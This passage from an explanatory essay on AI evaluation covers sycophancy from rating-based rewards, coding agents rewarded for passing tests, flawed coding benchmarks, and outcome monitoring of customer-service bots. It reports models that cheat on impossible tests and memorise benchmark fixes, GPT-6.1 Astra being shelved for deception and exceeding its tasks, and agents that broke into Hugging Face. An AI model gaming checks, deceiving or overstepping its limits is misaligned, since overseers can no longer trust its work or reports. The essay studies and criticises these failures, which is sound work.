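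OpenAI argues that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is a good reason to collect the ratings, but a weaker reason to use them as a reward. Staff could instead read a sample of the answers that users disliked, find out what went wrong and correct it, without teaching the model to seek approval. This would be slower and would use far less of the data, but it would keep the ratings available as a check on the model.

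In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. A delayed rating is probably better than an instant one, because by then the user knows how the advice turned out. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and a company might be tempted to measure it by whether people come back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the people who got the worse advice were more inclined to return.

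### Whether the new checks held

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, could block a launch even if the A/B test had good results. It said it would give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early and add sycophancy tests to the launch process. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

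A sycophancy test has to distinguish flattery from ignorance, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes one way to do this. A model answers each question twice, once as written and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions it gets wrong both times cancel out, so the rise in errors measures only how much the user's opinion swayed it. Such tests would probably have detected the April update's sycophancy if the flattery extended to facts, but they would have been less useful for the bakery, where there is no answer key.

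OpenAI's models can still be sycophantic. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time when given no special instructions. The tests offered two possible answers, so a neutral model would have agreed about 50% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI's largest models may behave differently.

Better evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the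 limits of its task. The decision held back a model that OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement in work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

These faults are different from sycophancy, so the case does not establish that OpenAI would now block a model for being too agreeable. It also shows that one version's test results are a poor guide to how the next will behave. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, it reported a new test based on an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when run without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Within four weeks OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor, partly for exceeding its tasks. By then OpenAI had added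 a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and decided what to do when the model did not meet it, as it had decided in April 2025 to overrule its own testers.

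## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read a company's code, edit it and run it. Developers usually train and compare these agents by whether the agents' code passes automated tests, which are small programs that run other code and check the result. Unlike a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, a passed test doesn't depend on anybody liking the code. But code that passes can still be unsafe, hard to read or wrong in cases nobody tested, and tests sometimes fail correct code.

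### Why tests became the standard

Reinforcement learning requires scores for a huge number of attempts, and a computer can run tests quickly without anyone having to read the code. Programmers already write tests to catch their own mistakes, and open-source projects keep a public history of their fixes. Benchmark makers can therefore take a bug that someone fixed years ago, along with the tests written for the fix, and turn them into a task for a coding agent.

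SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of coding problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each problem. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after, to check that the fix broke nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

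Suppose the hotel-software company asks an agent to repair the function that counts the nights in a booking. The company's test checks that a stay from 3 to 5 March is two nights. Code that subtracts the arrival day of the month from the departure day passes the test, but it returns -28 nights for a stay from 30 March to 2 April.

A second test would catch that mistake, but other faults are harder to test for. The agent might write a new date calculator when the company already has one, and somebody might later correct one and forget the other. It might also choose confusing names or leave the documentation out of date. The function would still return the right number, but later changes would take longer.

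Security flaws are easy to miss because they may appear only when an attacker enters something that ordinary users never would. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic's model of that name produced working code in 59.8% of 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities, but met the security standard in only 19.0%. Compagna works for Endor Labs, which sells security products. The gap is probably smaller in work that has little to do with security.

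### Passing without doing the task

An agent that can edit the tests may delete one that fails. It can also write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. In the booking example, a function that always returns 2 would pass and earn the reward.

Anthropic checks for this by giving its models coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated in 37.5% of attempts, or 20% when the instructions told it not to. The rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45% and 37.5%. Anthropic has released newer models since. The rate in everyday work should also be lower, because an agent has less reason to cheat on a problem it can solve. Still, a company can't rely on instructions alone if a model told not to cheat does so in one attempt in five.

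OpenAI documented a subtler case in its own model GPT-5.2. The task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes, and it then wrote the setting. It broke no rule, but it passed partly by using information about later changes to Django, and it would not have such information about a company's private code.

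### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations in the models caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

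The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details the task description never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features outside the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

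A proxy can therefore penalise good work as well as reward bad work. If developers trained a model on these problems, it would receive no reward for many correct repairs and some reward for guessing or remembering the names the tests expect.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the page *SWE-bench Verified*. If 16% is right, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve by solving sound problems.

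Coding agents could still gain from remembering benchmark problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

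OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they account for at least ten percentage points of that top score.

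### What maintainers would accept

The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge (add to the official code). Their judgement covers much of what tests leave out. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes addressed 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and all the changes they saw had passed the tests, except for a few included as extra checks.

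The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. The AI results therefore need adjusting for how strict or inconsistent reviewers are. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

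Some of the rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported fault, so the tests had missed the kinds of failure they were meant to catch.

The gap looks larger when expressed as time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of solving problems that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if it meant satisfying the maintainers. Both are rough estimates, because the benchmark contains few long problems. A smaller study in 2025 had also compared test results with human review, but it covered only one model and 18 tasks, and the researchers judged the code themselves.

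The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. The experiment therefore measures how often a first draft is good enough, and some of the rejected changes may have needed only a small correction. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. All five models are now old.

The 24-point figure also depends on assuming that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a check of 27 problems, the tests had rejected valid changes on only one. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests far more often, but it looked at problems chosen because a model struggled with them. A flawed test may also still reject a change that is wrong for other reasons. If the tests often reject good changes, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

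### A benchmark that asks whether code is fit to merge

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build the maintainers' judgement into the score. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the developer listed what a good change must do and marked some requirements as *blockers*, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many requirements it meets, with more important ones counting for more.

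Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch, and an AI reviewer judges whether the code follows the project's conventions. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Another AI model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that correct work is not rejected over a name. The task writers also try to cheat their own scoring with deliberately bad solutions, and check that a valid but unusual solution passes.

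In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of a long warning. The maintainer had said that code with this problem could not be merged.

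The table compares four models on SWE-bench Pro and on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, using results reported by The Decoder and by Lu and colleagues in June 2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, so test scores were still useful for comparing models, but the scores were a much poorer guide to how often a model's work would be acceptable. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from stricter standards.

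In October Cognition released a harder version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a fault that also exists in similar code, the agent should find and repair it in both places.

The new version separates some models that had scored similarly on the old one. GPT-6 Astra led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 6 points on version 1.1 and by 16.5 points on version 2.0, where it scored 42.8% to Argon's 26.3%. A company choosing between them from the older scores alone could have thought the difference was minor.

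Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). This was the best result in Anthropic's own comparison, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so those two scores are not directly comparable. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

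Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. If 60% of a model's changes cleared every blocker and those changes earned 80% of the available points on average, its score would be 48%. The share of Fable's changes that cleared every blocker must therefore be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher.

### Whether merging is also a proxy

A company wants software that keeps working and is easy to change. A maintainer who approves a change is predicting that it will serve that goal. FrontierCode replaces the maintainer's approval with written requirements and has an AI reviewer judge some of them. Like CarCorp's definition of a good lead, the final score is several steps removed from the company's goal.

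Maintainers make mistakes too. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes that projects had already merged, which suggests that approval depends partly on who reviews a change and when. Cognition found subtle faults in many of the merged changes it used as starting points, and its reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. In one case, an AI agent checking the benchmark found a security hole in code that the project had accepted.

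Developers may also start optimising for FrontierCode scores. Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models cannot memorise them, but they invite every developer to have its models evaluated, so developers can still select whichever model version scores best. Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 of the benchmark "Not enough info".

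A company can learn more by testing agents on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, not all of them programming. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

To judge merged code, the hotel-software company would need to measure outcomes such as the faults hotels report, the changes engineers later undo and the time it takes to modify the code a year after merging. The amount of code written can't replace these measures, because an unnecessary second date calculator would increase it. The company should also compare the agent's changes with human changes of similar difficulty. If engineers give the agent only easy jobs, its code will have few faults even if the agent is careless.

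Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.2 includes a testimonial from a programmer at the software company Vercel, who said that projects his team had worked on for weeks were finished and approved within days. Franzen notes that Anthropic selected the testimonials, and suggests that teams measure for themselves how long review takes and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Both measures are useful, but they cover only the period before the code is merged.

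Review can get worse as agents produce more code. Suppose the company's engineers have 20 hours a week for reviewing and spend half an hour on each change, so they can review 40 changes. If an agent raises the number of changes to 80, they must either leave half waiting or spend 15 minutes on each. Hurried reviewers will probably miss more faults and so approve a larger share of the changes. The merge rate would then rise while the code got worse, and the company might not find out until hotels started reporting wrong bookings.

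## Monitoring outcomes after deployment, with customer-service bots as the example

The hotel-software company can use *outcome monitoring* instead of waiting for hotels to report wrong bookings. This means regularly comparing a deployed system's outcome measures with a baseline or a control group. It suits customer service well because customers who did not get help usually come back within days. But firms often announce a bot's achievements before making such a comparison, and two of them later had to retract part of their claims.

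### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist. ITPro reported that the bank declared 45 customer service jobs redundant at the end of July, claiming that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

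The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, disputed this, claiming in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and called this an error. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, later told an employee who had lost her job, "We made a mistake", according to Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses*.

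According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank's management admitted that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank conceded calls had risen. The bank's statement did not mention call volumes.

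The bank's claim and the union's could both be true. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*), or 250,000 in a five-day week. If calls would have grown by 2% to 255,000 without the bot, a bot that removed 2,000 of them would have left staff with 253,000, which is 3,000 more than before. The bank had to compare calls with the number it would have received without the bot to judge the bot, but it needed a forecast of total calls to decide how many people to employ.

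The claimed reduction was also less than 1% of weekly calls, and a bank's call volume can easily change by that much from one week to the next. Divided among 45 jobs, it comes to about nine calls per person per working day. Even if the bank had measured it perfectly, a reduction that small would hardly have justified 45 redundancies unless the calls were unusually long.

### What Klarna claimed and what it took back

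Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published many more figures. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna announced in February 2024 that a bot running on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. *Klarna*, a customer profile on OpenAI's website, lists the company's claims for the bot's first month. The bot held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and Klarna expected the bot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

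The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, because a bot that just got rid of customers quickly would probably have increased them. But Klarna had changed other things too. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that some manuals for human agents had been poor and that better ones were now helping both the agents and the bot. He was speaking in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in both Klarna and OpenAI. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he also admitted Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and lists of common questions. Some of the 25% fall may therefore come from better manuals, and a company that already has good help pages should expect a smaller gain from a bot.

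In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. The company told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first", though many reports treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the hiring scheme had two freelance agents at that point.

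Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the fall in quality, and Klarna claimed in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that the bot had caused no drop in customer satisfaction. He later said that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher when a skilled person deals with them. This may explain how quality could fall without lowering average satisfaction. Suppose nine in ten questions are simple. If the bot raises satisfaction with those from 80% to 82% and lowers it for the hard ones from 70% to 52%, the average stays at 79%.

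By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna claimed that its bot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive found that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Klarna also had 32% more active users, so its spending per user had fallen by about 10%. That fall is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it, since a growing company may spend less per user for other reasons. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs and that customers had complained of generic answers.

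In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described AI answering easy questions and human help becoming a "VIP experience" for everyone who wants it, CX Dive reported. Klarna was hiring some of its keenest customers as part-time agents, and he claimed that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". At a conference that month, Klarna said the bot was doing the work of 850 agents, according to Charter. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) noted that the company had by then deleted the 2024 press release. Klarna continues to use AI. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, it credited AI-enabled productivity for an 8% fall in operating expenses since 2022, a period in which revenue doubled. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage in November.

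### Writing down the goal before the launch

The hotel-software company can avoid Klarna's trouble with cost by working out beforehand how much harm would cancel the bot's savings. Suppose a support problem costs $5 if a person handles it and $1 if the bot does, and each hotel has five problems a year. The bot then saves $20 per hotel each year. If losing a hotel costs the company $1,200 in profit, the savings disappear if the bot drives away one extra hotel in 60 each year.

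This calculation lets the company test the goal "keep hotels happy" by running a trial that could detect a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of hotels that leave each year. A manager who has seen only the $20 figure has no reason to look for that rise.

The next step is to choose outcome measures that nobody has tuned the bot on, such as repeat contacts within two weeks, complaints and cancellations. A hotelier who gives up on the chat window may phone or send an email, so the company has to count repeat contacts through every channel. Somebody other than the bot should decide whether two contacts concern the same problem.

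A badly chosen measure can improve while the service gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a fault gave some users very poor search results. Bing's managers had been using searches per user and revenue per user as signs of success. During the experiment, the first rose by more than 10% and the second by more than 30%. People searched again when they could not find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

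Kohavi and colleagues solved the puzzle by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = searches per session × sessions per user × number of users

A *session* is a burst of activity in which someone usually has one thing to look up. More searches per session are generally bad, because the user is taking longer to find something, while more sessions per user are generally good, because people are coming back. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so total searches can rise for either reason. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the main measure.

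Support contacts can be split the same way, into contacts per problem and problems per hotel. A good bot should lower the number of contacts per problem. The number of problems per hotel depends mostly on the software, although a bot that gives wrong instructions may raise it.

### A baseline and a holdout group

The company should record its measures for at least a year before launch, because hotels have busy and quiet seasons. It should also settle the definitions before launch. Otherwise, someone disappointed by the results may be tempted to change "within two weeks" to "within one week".

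A baseline shows whether things have changed but not why. At Commonwealth Bank, a comparison with earlier weeks could not separate the bot's effect from whatever else was making customers call. To estimate what would have happened without the bot, the hotel company can randomly keep some customers off the system as a *holdout group*. As in an A/B test, price rises, new faults and busy seasons should affect both groups about equally. If the company rewrites its manuals, as Klarna did, it should also give the new ones to the people serving the holdout group, so that the difference between the groups still reflects the bot.

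The company should randomly assign each hotel to either the bot or a person, rather than assigning each problem separately. If a hotel got the bot on Monday and a person on Tuesday, then cancelled in December, the company couldn't tell which of them had caused the cancellation.

The analysis must also keep each hotel in its assigned group, whatever the hotel does. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that about 30% of Klarna's customers did not use the bot, most often because they began by typing "Agent" to ask for a person. If the hotel company dropped such customers from the bot group, it would remove the people who most distrust bots from that group but not from the comparison group. The company has to decide whether to offer the bot, and keeping these customers in measures the effect of offering it.

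Firms can run such trials on a large scale. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping platform. The platform added generative AI to seven kinds of customer-facing work, including a chatbot that answered questions before a sale. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much the AI added to what the firm was already doing. These experiments are much better evidence that AI can improve a service than a before-and-after comparison would be. But sales measure the platform's success, and the trials lasted only months, so they don't show whether buyers were still pleased with their purchases later.

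### How many customers the trial needs

Suppose 20% of hotels that contact support with a problem have to come back about it within two weeks, and the company wants to notice if the bot raises this to 21%. Let p be the usual rate, δ the change to detect and n the number of hotels in each group. The difference between the two groups' rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about

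√(2p(1 − p)/n)

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, the trial would miss it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

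For a rise from 20% to 21%, n is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01², or 25,600 hotels per group.

| Change in repeat contacts | Hotels needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 20.5% | 102,400 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,400 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,024 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many hotels. The calculation includes only hotels that contact support during the trial, and it uses each one's first problem. If half the enrolled hotels never contact support, the company has to enrol twice as many.

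Most companies would rather not withhold a new product from half their customers. If the company holds out only 10% of hotels, it needs about 14,200 hotels without the bot and 128,000 with it to match the precision of an equal split. The holdout group needs at least 12,800 hotels for that precision, however many others have the bot.

Many firms have too few customers for a trial this sensitive. With 3,000 hotels that contact support, split evenly between two groups, the company could reliably detect only a rise of about four percentage points or more, such as from 20% to 24%. It should then say that the trial can rule out a severe decline but not a modest one. The loss of one extra hotel in 60 is easier to detect. If 10% of hotels normally leave in a year, the formula gives about 5,200 hotels per group, although the company has to wait a year for the result.

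### Guardrails and a rule for stopping

The company may launch the bot to save money, but it also needs guardrail metrics, which the bot must not make worse. Repeat contacts, complaints and the time it takes to reach a human would be sensible choices.

Teams often make the mistake of treating a guardrail as safe because the change in it is not statistically significant. Suppose the trial has 25,600 hotels in each group and repeat contacts are 0.5 points higher with the bot, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.2. The result is not significant, but it is compatible with the one-point rise the company was worried about. A stricter rule is to launch only if the whole interval lies below the largest rise the company is willing to accept, so that a trial too small to rule out a larger rise does not pass.

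The company should also decide in advance when to stop the bot. If managers check the results five times and stop it at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of raising a false alarm over a harmless bot. A simple correction is to divide the 5% between the checks and require significance at the 1% level each time. This makes real harm slower to detect, so a team that expects serious harm may reasonably accept more false alarms. Some events should stop the bot without a statistical test. For example, if it cancels a guest's booking by mistake, the company should find out why before restarting it.

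Somebody needs the authority to act on the rule. An organisation that has already announced redundancies or told investors about its savings will find it harder to accept a bad result. Commonwealth Bank announced its job cuts within about two months of launching its voice bot.

### When everyone is going to get the bot

Managers who refuse to keep any customers off the system permanently can still learn a good deal from a *staggered rollout*, in which regions or groups of customers get the bot at different times, preferably in random order. The groups still waiting serve as a temporary control group.

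Suppose repeat contacts rise from 20% to 23% in the regions that get the bot in March, and from 20% to 22% in those that don't get it until June. The two-point rise without the bot might have another cause, such as a faulty software update, so the best estimate of the bot's effect is one percentage point, rather than the three that a before-and-after comparison would give. This assumes that the two sets of regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Randomising which regions get the bot first makes that assumption more plausible, as do similar trends in both sets before March.

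In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used a firm's staggered rollout of an AI assistant to study 5,172 human customer-support agents. The AI suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced ones improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The firm did not randomise the order in which agents got access, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it is much stronger than comparing one month with the next.

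### Reading random conversations and checking groups

The company can use numbers to decide where to look, but somebody also has to read a random sample of all conversations, including those the bot marked as solved. Reviewers who read only complaints will miss the hotelier who followed a wrong instruction without noticing. It helps to mix in conversations handled by people and remove signs of who answered, since reviewers may judge a bot more harshly or more kindly than a colleague.

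Klarna once ran part of such a test by accident. Its rule was that customers should always know whether they were talking to AI, but a bug left this unclear in a few thousand early conversations. Staff read the transcripts and concluded that the bot was doing well. Customers' reactions in those conversations are useful evidence because they did not depend on the customers' opinions of bots. But the staff knew that AI had written the answers, and they worked for a company that wanted the project to succeed.

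The company should check important groups of customers separately. Researchers auditing the hospital risk score found its problem only when they compared Black and White patients. Suppose 5% of hotels write in a language that the bot handles badly, and their repeat contacts rise from 20% to 30%. If the rate for everyone else falls to 19.5%, the overall rate is still about 20%.

These checks can miss changes in small groups. In a trial with 25,600 hotels on each side, a group that makes up 5% of hotels has 1,280 per side, which is enough to detect a rise of about 4.5 points but not one of two. A company that checks 20 groups should also expect about one significant difference by chance, even if the bot affects nobody. It should name the groups it is most concerned about before the trial and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

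### Outcomes that take a year to arrive

The company wants to know by April whether the bot will drive customers away in December. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for combining several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The company uses old records of both the short-term measures and the eventual renewals to estimate how likely a hotel is to renew given its short-term results. It then calculates this prediction, called the *surrogate index*, for every hotel in the current trial. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

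In this invented example, the only short-term measure is the number of repeat contacts in the first three months.

| Repeat contacts | Renewal rate in old records | Share of hotels with the bot | Share of holdout group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 50% | 55% |
| One or two | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Three or more | 70% | 20% | 15% |

The predicted renewal rate is 85.5% with the bot and 86.6% without it, so the company should expect the bot to lower its renewal rate by 1.1 percentage points. That is less than the break-even drop of 1.7 points.

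The method depends mainly on an assumption called *surrogacy*, which is that the bot affects renewals only through the short-term outcomes the company has measured. This assumption would fail if the bot made getting help so tiresome that hotels stopped asking and moved to a competitor. Because these hotels would have few repeat contacts, the company would wrongly predict a high renewal rate for them. Adding more short-term measures, such as how often staff log in, makes the assumption more plausible but cannot prove it. The method also assumes that the old relationship between repeat contacts and renewals still holds, which it may not if a cheaper competitor has appeared since.

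Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that already had nine years of results. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. This is encouraging, but one job-training programme is little evidence about hotels, so the company should keep the holdout group until December and compare the predictions with actual renewals.

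Customers also change their behaviour as they learn what to expect, and a short trial misses this. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied such learning at Google in *Focusing on the Long-term*. More advertisements on a search page bring in more money at first, but users who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. To measure this learning, the researchers showed two random groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

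Google researchers found that users' willingness to click on advertisements depended on the quality of those they had seen and clicked before. They built a model that predicted this long-term effect from short-term measures. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, a change it would probably have rejected if it had relied on a short experiment measuring revenue.

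The hotel company could copy the method by giving both groups the same bot after six months and counting how many hotels immediately ask for a person. If hotels that have used the company's bot for six months do so more often than newcomers, using the bot has made them more likely to avoid it. Siemiatkowski believed that terrible experiences with older chatbots had led many Klarna customers to ask for a person immediately.

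### Results for the easy cases only

Companies often report how a bot did on the conversations it handled itself. Commonwealth Bank introduced a new service platform after the episode with the 45 jobs, and claims that about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Tarre explains that the platform sends fraud disputes down a fixed path and passes customers who seem vulnerable to a human specialist. This design is sensible, but it means the 84.6% comes from a selected set of conversations. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the bank counts customers who stop typing.

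Lunar, a Nordic online bank, claims that 80% of its customer sessions end without a human and 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, quotes its technology chief as saying that this satisfaction rate is higher than when people answered everything. The comparison could mislead even if every number is right. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and human agents used to get the top rating on 75% of those and 45% of the hard ones. Their overall rate would have been 69%. A bot that answers only the easy questions and gets the top rating on 70% of them would appear to do better than the agents, although it does worse than they did on easy questions. Lunar could check this by sending a random sample of easy questions to human agents and comparing the ratings.

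The difficulty is more serious when the system's own decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the *selective labels* problem. Their main example is bail, where a court can observe whether defendants commit crimes while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. If the hotel company lets its bot refuse refunds, it will learn about a wrongful refusal only if the customer protests. Analysing the existing records cannot fully fix this, so the company has to send a random sample of refusals to a person who decides each case afresh.

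### Queues, updates and rare disasters

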